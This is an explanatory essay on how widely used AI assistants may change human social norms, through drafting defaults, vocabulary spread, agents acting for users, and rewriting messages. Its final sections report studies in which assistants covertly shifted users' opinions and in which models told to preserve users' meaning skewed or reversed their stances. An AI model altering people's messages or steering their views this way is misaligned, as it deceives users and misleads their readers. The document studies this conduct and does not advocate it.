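# How mass-deployed AI assistants shape human social norms

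## What a social norm is and how an assistant could change one

People ask AI assistants to draft messages, summarize what others have written, advise on awkward situations and, increasingly, run errands such as booking a table. Many of these tasks involve social norms, the mostly unwritten rules about how people should treat one another. Developers usually want an assistant to follow its users' norms, but an assistant that takes part in a very large number of human interactions may also change those norms, even if nobody intends it.

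The entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats norms as a group's rules about which conduct it requires, permits or forbids, kept in place by social pressure. One example is how soon to answer a message. In many offices, a colleague who writes in the morning expects a reply that day, and someone who replies after a week starts with an apology. No manager made this rule, and people notice a late reply even though most could not say exactly when a reply becomes late.

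### Expectations and sanctions

Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defined a social norm by what people believe about one another. A rule for a type of situation is a social norm if enough people in a population know that it applies and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think one ought to follow it. Some people must also believe that the others might reward or punish them. An office worker who answers messages the same day only because her colleagues do so and she thinks they expect it of her is following a norm. If she learned that they left messages unanswered for a week and did not mind waiting, she would stop hurrying.

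People differ on how many others are "enough", and each acts on a private guess about whether that number has been reached. A norm can also exist when hardly anyone visibly follows it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers whom Turnbull described in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help, which they would have been obliged to repay. The norm of returning favours governed their behaviour, but an observer counting returned favours would have missed it.

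Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict, and she uses game theory to show how a norm changes those situations. Suppose two colleagues each want quick answers from the other but would rather take their own time, which makes their situation a prisoner's dilemma. With Bicchieri's payoffs, each gets 3 if both answer promptly and 1 if both answer late. If only one answers late, that person gets 4 and the other gets 0. Somebody who cares only about those payoffs will always answer late. A norm follower most prefers that both answer promptly, then that both answer late, then being late with a prompt partner, and least of all being prompt with a late partner. For two people with these preferences, the dilemma becomes a coordination game in which it is stable for both to answer promptly or for both to answer late.

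In the second game, the norm follower's better choice depends on how likely they think the other person is to answer promptly. Suppose the norm follower's four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let *p* be the probability that the other person answers promptly. Answering promptly is then worth 3*p* on average, and answering late is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, so promptness is better when *p* is above one half. Other values would move this threshold but not remove it. The norm can therefore collapse without any change in people's tastes if their estimates of *p* fall far enough. An assistant that tells its users how quickly most people reply is giving them such an estimate.

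Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, centre their account on approval and disapproval instead. They begin with convention, which they define, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. English speakers say "hello" when they pick up the phone because other people do, and another word would work just as well. The formal test for a convention is to imagine rewriting a person's memories so that everybody had always answered the phone with a different word. The person would then start using that word, and the more memories we changed, the likelier the switch would be. The smallest fraction of changed memories that would produce the switch measures how much precedent a new behaviour needs.

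A sanction, in their vocabulary, is any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval, even a mild reminder. The person it concerns need not hear it. Gossip about a colleague who never writes back still teaches listeners that people disapprove of not replying. Sanctioning can itself be conventional, with people frowning on what they have seen others frown on. If a pattern of sanctioning is "generic", meaning that it extends across much of a society and applies even to strangers, the behaviour it encourages is a norm. On this account, the reply norm consists in people who have never met finding a week's silence rude and showing it in ways that others recognize.

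The two definitions agree about most cases but can differ when nobody enforces an expectation. Bicchieri allows for norms without enforcement, since some people will meet an expectation simply because they think it legitimate. For Leibo and colleagues, a norm requires a pattern of sanctioning. Suppose an office still expects same-day replies, but nobody ever remarks on late ones. Bicchieri could still call this a norm, while Leibo and colleagues would call it at most a remnant of one.

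### Habits, conventions, opinions and laws

Some people clear their inbox every morning because unread messages bother them. This is a habit, like Bicchieri's example of brushing one's teeth, because they would continue even if everybody else stopped. People end messages with "Best" because others do, but leaving it out offends nobody, so it is a convention and not a norm. The same conduct can be optional in one group and a norm in another. Bicchieri notes that informal dress on Fridays is optional in an office, whereas members of a Los Angeles gang may treat a dress code as proof of loyalty and punish anyone who breaks it.

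A person's private opinion is what they think is right, regardless of what others think, and a whole population can hold private opinions that contradict its norms. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when people privately agree but each believes they are the exception. For example, everyone in an office might wish that evening messages could wait until morning, but still answer them at ten at night because they assume their colleagues expect it. They already think the practice is bad, so persuading them of that would achieve nothing, but telling them what their colleagues think could end it.

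Unlike social norms, laws have formal sanctions and, usually, a procedure for changing them. Leibo and colleagues class laws, along with proverbs, as explicit norms because people can state them in standard wording. People recognize implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, but cannot state them in any agreed wording. Explicit and implicit norms can conflict over the same act. For example, a road may have a posted limit of 65 miles per hour while drivers expect one another to do 75. Similar conflicts are common with reply times, as when a company handbook allows 24 hours but the team considers three hours slow. A user who asks an assistant how long a reply can wait will probably get a definite answer, so the assistant puts into words a rule that the user's colleagues have never stated.

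### How norms change

*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* lists some familiar reversals: the turn against smoking in public places, the growing acceptance of same-sex marriage in many countries, and the sudden rejection of handshakes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such change is often neither gradual nor conscious, partly because moving first is hard even when many people want the same thing. A team member who stops answering messages at night looks idle if they are the first to do so, but not if they are the tenth. Leibo and colleagues describe how an unpopular norm can therefore last a long time and then give way quickly, since each person who abandons it makes it easier for the next. The number of people who have actually changed may matter less than the number who seem to have. Bicchieri observes that a small, vocal minority or a celebrity's endorsement can be enough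 to create the impression of a critical mass.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known experimental evidence on critical mass. The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly paired members of a group, showed both the same picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Pairs earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Participants didn't know how large their group was and saw only their own and their partner's choices. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates, who used a different name and never switched.

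In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end, and those who had tried it during the game had mostly gone back to the old one. In the five groups where the minority was 25% or more, a majority took up the new name. With minorities of 25 to 27%, between 72 and 100% of the others adopted it. In one matched pair of groups, the group where the new name caught on had just one more confederate than the group where it failed.

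Centola and colleagues warned against treating 25% as a universal figure. In their model, people choose whatever name has worked best in the encounters they remember. The minority needed to change the norm is smaller when memories are short and larger when they are long, but well below half in both cases. Earlier simulations of language change had put the threshold at 10%, and observational work on women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or even 40%. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* later reported simulations of 1,000 people in which a committed minority under 19% never spread its behaviour within 50,000 time steps and one over 25% always did so quickly. Between those sizes, the speed depended on how many of the simulated people were what the modellers call explorers.

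The experiment with faces is further limited as evidence about norms because it tested a convention. Participants lost money when they failed to match, but nobody thought less of them, and they had no attachment to the old name. Centola and colleagues extended their model to people with a bias towards the established behaviour and found that only slightly larger minorities were needed, but they did not test this in the experiment. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni and colleagues (2020) used a design closer to ordinary life in one respect. Participants' preferences changed gradually during a large laboratory experiment, so pressure to conform could hold an old pattern in place after tastes had begun to change.

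People also change norms deliberately, as in the organized efforts against littering, smoking and child marriage that Leibo and colleagues mention. Laws are often the most practical instrument because a legislature can rewrite them directly, which nobody can do with a shared sense of how late is too late. People may at first obey a new law only where someone might catch them, then come to endorse it after enough repetition. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out, however, that interventions from above tend to follow shifts in attitude and growing social pressure.

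### One system in a billion conversations

Leibo and colleagues claim that no individual acting alone can change what is appropriate among strangers. Friends can settle between themselves who pays for dinner, because they are few and share a history. Among strangers, a person who breaks a convention can disrupt it on that occasion but cannot replace it. On this account, people follow precedent, meaning what they remember a great many others doing, and one person's deviation adds almost nothing to those memories. A convention changes only when a large fraction of the population switches, which creates enough new precedents for the rest to follow.

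Assistants are hard to place in this scheme, first because so many people use them. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The true number of people may be lower, since OpenAI acknowledges that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Even so, the figure is about a seventh of humanity. Use is also concentrated in one app. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said people spent four times as much total time in it as in the next largest AI app.

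An assistant's manners come from its training and from the instructions it is given in use. The developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it by people, and the model picks up how they greet, refuse and apologize. Human raters then compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards those they prefer. The developer also writes a specification, a document setting out how the assistant should behave, and trains the model to fit it. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a product, adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that users do not normally see. An apology at the top of a drafted reply might come from old emails that began "Sorry for the delay", from raters who liked contrite drafts, or from a line about courtesy in the specification or the system prompt.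 Far fewer people shape the later stages than wrote the training text, and although developers can build separate models for particular communities, a change to a general-purpose model reaches all its users.

Suppose a developer adjusts its assistant so that drafts of late replies no longer apologize. This is a single decision, like an individual's change of habit, but the result could reach the inboxes of a vast number of people within days, and for some of them it could make up a noticeable share of the messages they read. The argument that individuals cannot change norms depends on one actor making up a tiny share of everyone else's experience, which is not the case here. Leibo and colleagues also conjecture that newcomers to a population adopt its norms. That is plausible for a newcomer who encounters far more precedent than they supply, but an assistant at this scale supplies a good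 deal of it.

When people change a norm together, each of them decides to join in, risks disapproval for moving early and can go back if the change seems a mistake. Copies of one model make no such separate decisions and risk no disapproval for going first, so an assistant is not a collective in the usual sense either. The copies look more like the confederates in the experiment with faces, which Centola and colleagues compared to the confederates that governments and organizations plant in online discussions. The user count, a seventh of humanity, should not be compared with the 25% threshold, because users can ignore or edit what an assistant suggests. What matters is the share of people's encounters in which the assistant's influence runs in one consistent direction, which user counts do not measure.

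People may not treat an assistant's conduct as a precedent for human conduct at all. For example, an assistant answers in seconds, but people don't conclude that their colleagues should too. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo and colleagues argue that communities confer personhood, meaning the status of a participant with rights and responsibilities. On that view, an assistant's praise or reproach has the force of a social sanction only to the extent that people grant it that force.

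Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people apply social norms to machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews decades of studies in which people apply norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers, even though they know they are dealing with computers. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at eliciting cooperation, but the advantage disappeared when players learned that they faced a bot.

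People may therefore give less weight to an assistant's example when they know it is a machine. But the assistant can still influence norms in two ways that don't depend on people treating it as a member of the community. First, it can draft messages, which count as the conduct of the person who sends them under their own name. Second, it can tell users what other people do. A user can believe a statement such as "most people reply within a day" without caring what the assistant itself does.

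### Four steps of evidence

Researchers who study assistants measure several things that resemble norm change but fall short of it. A four-step scale ranks these by how close they are to norm change.

| Step | What researchers find | In the case of messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed wording or behaviour | People write or act differently | Late replies go out without an apology |
| 2. Changed private opinion | People judge differently for themselves | More people think a two-day wait is fine |
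| 3. Changed expectations about others | People revise their beliefs about what others do or think one ought to do | More people believe their colleagues accept a two-day wait |
| 4. Changed sanctioning | People approve or disapprove of different things | Colleagues stop chasing or grumbling after two days |

Only changed expectations and changed sanctioning show that a norm has moved, because Bicchieri defines norms by expectations and Leibo and colleagues define them by sanctions. A change in behavior or private opinion is not enough. Someone may drop the apology from a late reply because the assistant's draft lacked one, yet still feel slighted when others do the same. Someone may come to think a two-day wait acceptable but keep answering within the hour because they assume others are stricter. A changed expectation counts even if it is mistaken, because people act on what they believe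 about others. If people only come to believe that others reply more slowly, a convention may have shifted. On Bicchieri's definition, a shift in the norm also involves a change in what people believe others think they owe one another.

Changed wording is still worth measuring, because other people who read enough of those unapologetic replies may revise their expectations. Finding out whether they do requires a separate measurement.

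Researchers can measure expectations by asking people what most of their colleagues would think of a two-day wait for a reply, as well as what they think of it themselves. Sanctioning is harder to observe, but Leibo and colleagues describe a method that Mathew and Boyd used in 2014 among the Turkana, a nomadic pastoral people of north-west Kenya. Participants heard stories about a warrior who contributed little to a cattle raid and said whether they would criticize him, refuse to lend him an animal or forbid a daughter to marry him. They endorsed these penalties more often when the man was a coward than when he was merely unskilled, which suggests that they were responding to the breach of a norm rather than the poor result. In a similar study, researchers could describe a colleague who took four days to reply, vary whether an assistant had told participants that this was normal, and ask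 what they would say to him.

A study's method also limits how far up the scale it can reach. Yasseri and colleagues note that experiments can identify causes, surveys capture perceptions and attitudes, and field studies and digital records show behaviour in natural settings. An analysis of millions of emails may establish that wording has changed without showing what the senders believe. Computer simulations fall outside the scale because they contain no people. They can show that a mechanism would shift a norm if its assumptions held, and therefore which expectations or sanctions would be worth measuring.

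## Defaults that reach millions of people at once

A default is what an assistant says or does unless the user specifies otherwise. Someone who pastes in an email and asks for a reply usually doesn't specify the length, the greeting, or whether to apologize for answering late. The assistant has to decide each of these, and leaving out the apology is as much a default as including one. The user can then edit the draft or send it as is.

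Most research on defaults concerns simpler cases, such as forms with one option already ticked. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when it was not.

### Why people keep a default

Defaults can stick for three reasons. First, changing a draft takes effort, as does working out what to say instead. Second, users may treat a default as a recommendation. If the draft of a late reply contains no apology, a user who was unsure whether to include one may conclude that it isn't needed. Third, people who read the same phrase in many drafts may start using it in conversations that involve no assistant. Effort matters only while the user has the draft open, but implied advice and habits can last longer, so they matter more for norms.

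*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, all comparing people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the datasets, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, but it varied widely. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and negative in two. It was larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices.

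Two coders also rated how much each study's default looked like a recommendation, whether it looked like the status quo, and how much easier it was to keep than to change. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects. Ease made no detectable difference, but few studies made opting out very hard, as Chile did when it began requiring a notarized statement from people who did not want to be organ donors. The meta-analysis did not cover repeated exposure.

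These averages may be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs that journals had favoured positive results and found, if anything, that large effects were missing. But Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for such favouritism across a wider set of "nudges", small changes to how people encounter a choice. For nudges that restructure the options, which include defaults, the correction cut the average effect from 0.58 standard deviations to 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the analysis, and left open whether there was any average effect at all. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction assumes a symmetrical spread of true effects and so infers many unpublished negative results that may never have existed. Even on the corrected figures, some nudges have substantial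 effects, so it is safe to say that some defaults change what many people do. But nobody can predict the effect of an assistant's phrasing from an average across studies of pension plans and organ donation. These studies also measured only choices, the first step on the scale from changed behaviour to changed sanctioning.

### Why a default resembles a policy

If a developer drops apologies for late replies from its assistant's drafts, the change works like an office policy applied to many offices at once. Few users will know that anyone made a choice, and the default stays in force until the developer changes it. By contrast, when a colleague says over lunch that nobody needs to apologize for a late reply, the people who hear it know who said it and can disagree.

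A default can also be a policy that nobody decided on. A model may develop a tendency to overuse a particular word during training, without anyone at the company wanting it. Its replies vary between conversations but share this tendency, so users keep seeing the same word.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) simulate 2,000 speakers who choose between two synonyms, mostly by copying one of about six neighbours. The researchers added a source that always used the rarer word. When the source had six connections, like an ordinary speaker, it made little difference. When it was a hub connected to as much as 10% of the population, the word spread much further and reached speakers who had no direct contact with the hub. But the simulation assumes that people copy the hub as readily as a neighbour, so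 it cannot show that people copy assistants.

### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

The rest of the study by Yakura and colleagues tests that assumption on real people. Their expanded version, from July 2026, covers podcasts up to April of that year.

To find out which words ChatGPT uses unusually often, the researchers took texts that people had written before its release and had several GPT models polish, improve or clarify them. They then compared how many of the original and edited documents contained each word. If *p* is the share of documents containing a word, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The word's GPT score is the logarithm of its odds in the edited texts minus the logarithm of its odds in the originals, combined across models, instructions and sources. A word that appeared in 1% of the originals and 20% of the edited versions would score about 3.2, a roughly 25-fold increase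 in its odds. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4.

People can publish chatbot text containing words they never use themselves, so the researchers studied speech. They collected podcasts and kept only conversations between at least two people. To exclude scripted shows, they trained a classifier on human ratings of how often speakers hesitated, repeated themselves or corrected themselves. This left 824,634 episodes totaling 737,083 hours.

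To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out, they also built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same course over the previous six years. The heaviest weights went to "arc", "dose" and "convey". The researchers excluded close synonyms of "delve" and words that ChatGPT clearly over- or underuses, since its release could have affected those too.

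In months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than the synthetic control predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The estimated increases for education and business podcasts were just over 30%, but less certain. The estimates for a sample from all categories and for sports podcasts were a 9% increase and a 7% decrease, neither clearly different from zero. The effect was therefore strongest among people who probably read a lot of ChatGPT's prose, and the study does not establish that the general public picked up the word.

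Other words spread as "delve" did. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most (the top 1% of GPT scores), 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release, 13 of them clearly, while only two clearly became rarer. The researchers repeated the analysis using 28 earlier dates as pretend release dates and found no comparable rise in the favoured words. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

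Causes are still hard to establish in this field, as the linguist Tom Juzek warns in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. ChatGPT could have influenced the comparison words too, and podcast hosts and their guests are not typical speakers. Yakura and colleagues therefore added an experiment that randomly assigned the words people encountered. The 496 participants played a guessing game with a chatbot that described pictures, always using one of two everyday synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After each round, participants described the picture aloud. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot.

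In these last descriptions, participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's in 63% of cases. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The gap in usage is about as large as when people pick up words from each other in conversation. Still, it shows that exposure alone can change someone's wording, even when they gain nothing from the change and don't feel they have been given advice.

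The podcasts and the experiment both show only a change in wording, the first step of the scale. Nobody asked the podcasters whether they thought "delve" was a better word or believed others now expected it. The experiment also followed people for only a few minutes. Saying "mug" rather than "cup" is at most a convention, and people may not pick up rules about apology or promptness as easily.

### The fall of "delve"

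"Delve" peaked in podcasts around the middle of 2024 and then declined. Between November 2025 and April 2026, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the predicted level. That difference could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that the word had returned to normal. Across all podcast categories, its use was 35% below the predicted level, a result of borderline statistical significance. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

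In the meantime, newer models had come to use "delve" less. When editing scientific abstracts, GPT-3.5-turbo raised the odds of the word appearing about 380-fold and GPT-4o about 40-fold, while GPT-5 used it less than the human authors had. The word had also become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and people may have started to avoid it.

The change of models could explain most of the fall seen in written text. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted words in 14,262 papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" kept climbing. If researchers had been taking some of their wording directly from the tools, a change of model would change their papers without anyone deciding to write differently. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025)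 found a similar reversal in social media posts and formal writing, which moved towards the patterns of language models in early 2023 and away from them from late that year. It attributes the retreat to people avoiding stigmatized habits, but it measured style, which can't show why people changed how they wrote, and the models were changing over the same period.

Speech is more informative because speakers have to produce the words themselves. "Showcase" fell back in the conference papers but not in the podcasts, as one would expect if a new model changes drafts at once and people's habits more slowly. If habits change slowly, the quick fall of "delve" in speech is harder to attribute to the models alone. The drop across all podcast categories also followed a rise too small to distinguish from zero, so it is hard to explain as people losing a habit they had picked up. Yakura and colleagues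 suggest that speakers began to avoid the word because it made them seem inauthentic. That is probably part of the explanation, although it rests on one word and a borderline result.

### A norm against sounding like AI

People may avoid "delve" as a form of resistance, each deciding to keep a machine style they dislike out of their own. Avoiding it may also have become a new norm, with people expecting others to think less of them for using the word. Word counts would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether people are sanctioned for using it.

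Mild examples are easy to find. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already*, Miranda (2026) describes being told to use fewer em dashes because they make a post look generated, despite having used them since long before ChatGPT existed. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) showed 74 students in Vermont a short exchange about ghosting, or cutting off contact without explanation. One person says ghosting is never acceptable, the other says some situations are more complicated, and the first replies that "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as a remark about the text, such as its dashes, while others took it as a rebuke for the second person's stance or behaviour.

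Morgenstern and colleagues also studied 11,882 occasions on which editors of the English Wikipedia flagged a page as AI-generated. Students often thought a text sounded like AI when it was neutral and free of opinion, while the editors were often suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. Each group objected to what was out of place in its own setting, so accusing someone of using AI can help enforce style rules that predate the assistants.

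The Wikipedia data also show a way of sanctioning spreading among editors. At the end of 2025, most editors who gave a reason for a flag named some feature of the text. By September 2026, most just pointed to a shared guide, a detection tool or a noticeboard where other editors had discussed the page. Three very active editors began giving only a link, and others started doing the same about two months later. Those three placed about 70% of all the flags, so the total is a poor measure of how many people object to the flagged text, but the sequence fits the idea that people learn what to disapprove of by watching others.

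This evidence reaches the fourth step, changed sanctioning, since nobody could rebuke a person for sounding like ChatGPT before it existed. The evidence is still modest. These studies don't show how widely people expect such rebukes or how much they change their behaviour to avoid them, and there are signs that the norm is weak or confined to certain places. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports a benefit rather than a penalty, though only as a correlation. The conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied contained more dashes in 2026 than in any earlier year, well after the dash had acquired its reputation, although that rise rests on a single year.

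If the norm takes hold, it will harm some people who never used an assistant. Untrained readers do little better than chance at recognizing AI text, according to earlier experiments that Morgenstern and colleagues cite, so their suspicions will often be wrong. "Delve" is more common in African English than on the internet at large, according to an article from McGill University, and *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) argues that hostility to such words revives old attitudes about whose English counts as correct. A default can therefore change what people approve of even when they reject the default itself. Developers removed "delve" from their models, but that didn't help writers whose readers had already learned to distrust the word.

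### Agents that act for their users

When an assistant acts as an agent, its defaults govern what it does as well as what it says. They can determine how much notice it gives when cancelling a restaurant booking and whether it offers a reason, or how much it first offers for a used car and when it stops negotiating. Users may not think to specify these details, and the restaurant staff and sellers may not know whether they are dealing with someone's considered choice or a default.

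None of the studies above covered agents on such errands, so the evidence is very limited, and the argument extrapolates from findings on vocabulary and pension plans. The reasons people stick with a default also apply somewhat differently when an agent acts for them. Someone who delegates a cancellation may never read the message, so repeated exposure would affect the recipients more than the user. Overriding the default takes more foresight, because the user has to think of the issue before the agent acts.

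Agents could change what people observe. Suppose a restaurant gets 100 cancellations a week, 20 of them late, meaning less than two hours before the reservation. Agents then start handling 30 of the 100, drawn in proportion from early and late cancellers, and hold every table until the last minute in case the user's plans change. The other 70 customers still make 14 late cancellations, so the total rises from 20 to 44. If the agents instead cancelled as soon as they found a clash in the user's calendar, the total would fall to 14.

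Staff who saw late cancellations double might conclude that customers had become less considerate, a change in expectations, which is the third step on the scale. If they then became curt with everyone who cancelled late, or stopped minding, their sanctioning would also have changed. They might also start to demand deposits. Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) argues, without measuring the effect, that early habits of using AI become hard to reverse once organizations have built their procedures around them. A deposit system could well stay in place after the default that prompted it had changed.

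If staff knew that agents were responsible, they might learn to expect last-minute cancellations from agents but still hold people to the old standard, much as players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated less with a bot once they knew it was a bot. Researchers could test this by having agents cancel with different amounts of notice at different restaurants, telling only some of the staff about the agents, and later asking all of them how much notice a considerate customer gives.

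### Can users simply override a default?

Users can edit a draft, ask for another style or save a standing instruction, so one could object that defaults influence them only as much as they allow. Some evidence supports this. In four experiments and a meta-analysis, *The Limits of Defaults* found that the advantage of a default was trivial or absent when people had longer to decide. Defaults also change little when they match what people would have chosen anyway. In a donation study the paper cites, 82% agreed to donate when that was the default, 79% when they had to choose with no default, and 42% when the default was not to donate.

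But people often turn to an assistant to save time, and defaults had the most influence on short decisions. Users also cannot correct what they do not notice, and 97% of the participants in the synonym experiment missed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. Instructions may also fail. The McGill article describes a writer who could not get several models to stop using em dashes and an independent researcher who found much the same. Those tests were informal, and at least some involved models that have since been replaced.

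Users who override a default also change only their own messages. They still read what everyone else sends, and Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw a study of AI's effect on writing, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that even people who do not use the models are starting to write like them. How many users change their assistant's defaults therefore matters, but none of these studies measured it. Because users edit their drafts in different directions while unedited drafts all lean the same way, a default could shift what people usually read even if most users overrode it.

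## Assistants that rewrite and explain messages between people

An assistant's defaults fill in what a user has left open. Assistants also change what people have already chosen to say by polishing their drafts, and what people understand by summarizing or explaining messages from others. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) uses the standard term for this, AI-mediated communication, which covers any exchange in which an AI system helps produce or transform people's messages.

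Suppose someone has waited four days for a colleague's answer and writes an irritated reminder. She asks an assistant to improve it, and the version she sends begins with "No rush at all". Her colleague concludes that four days is fine. The colleague now has misleading evidence about what other people accept, even though neither of them has changed their own view of late replies.

*Behavioral contagion on social media*, which examined how much people reveal about themselves online, found that people's beliefs about what others did were closely related to their beliefs about what others approved of. It suggests that newcomers to a platform infer approval largely from behaviour. Posts show them what people do, while likes and comments show what people approve of. An assistant that rewrites posts and comments can therefore affect people's beliefs about both, and a norm depends on those beliefs.

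### Assistants with an opinion

The first research on this route studied how assistants affect the writer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided, while the others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side or the other. Participants with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue its side in any given sentence, although the model wrote only 11.5% of their sentences in full.

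Participants' opinions also shifted, by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most participants considered the suggestions balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with them.

Two further experiments by an overlapping team, published in March 2026, found the same pattern on other topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words shifted their views. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing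 had a weaker effect on another group. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance to track how each person's views changed. Warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect on their opinions.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. Because suggestions arrived before they had finished working out their own ideas, writers spent their time judging and elaborating on the assistant's. Topics raised in a suggestion were likely to appear in the essay even when the writer had not accepted the suggested text. Writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

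These experiments show changes in wording and private opinion, the first two steps of the scale, but only over a short period. Because researchers deliberately biased the assistants, the experiments don't show whether an ordinary assistant, asked only to improve someone's writing, would favour a side.

### Edits that are supposed to keep the meaning

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested this with nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They gave each model old Twitter posts to improve and single-sentence arguments to turn into posts, on 13 contested topics in all. In every request, they instructed the model to keep the user's voice and meaning. They worded each request in three ways and collected five answers to each.

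They then scored the opinion in every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five classifiers compared each text with the average of human texts labelled "in favour" and the average of those labelled "against". The overall score averaged their results, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. It put about 87% of the human posts and 90% of the human arguments on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. For example, one person used the tag "#feminist" and joked that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made her ugly. A Llama model turned this into a proud declaration, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

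All nine models introduced biases. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it made them more favourable to feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. The other models broadly followed the same pattern, though some had no clear bias on a few topics. A left-wing or right-wing lean can't fully explain this, since posts about both Clinton and Trump became more favourable. A general tendency to sound positive may be part of the cause.

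The main analysis left out edits that reversed the original's position, on the assumption that users would be unlikely to post them. But some models often produced such reversals, mostly in the direction of the model's bias. The table gives rates from Tsirtsis and colleagues for Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model they tested.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against |
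|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism (posts) | 61% | <1% | 19% | <1% |
| Climate change (posts) | 57% | 6% | 15% | <1% |
| Abortion (posts) | 17% | 2% | 6% | <1% |
| Atheism (posts) | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Gun control (arguments) | 32% | <1% | 21% | <1% |
| Death penalty (arguments) | <1% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

Some rewrites reverse a post's position because they lose its sarcasm. One post mocked a report of ice cracking in summer as "SO ALARMING" and tagged it as a hoax. A Ministral model rewrote the post as an earnest warning about thinning Arctic ice. A user would probably notice that change, but smaller shifts that leave a post on the same side of the debate are easier to miss.

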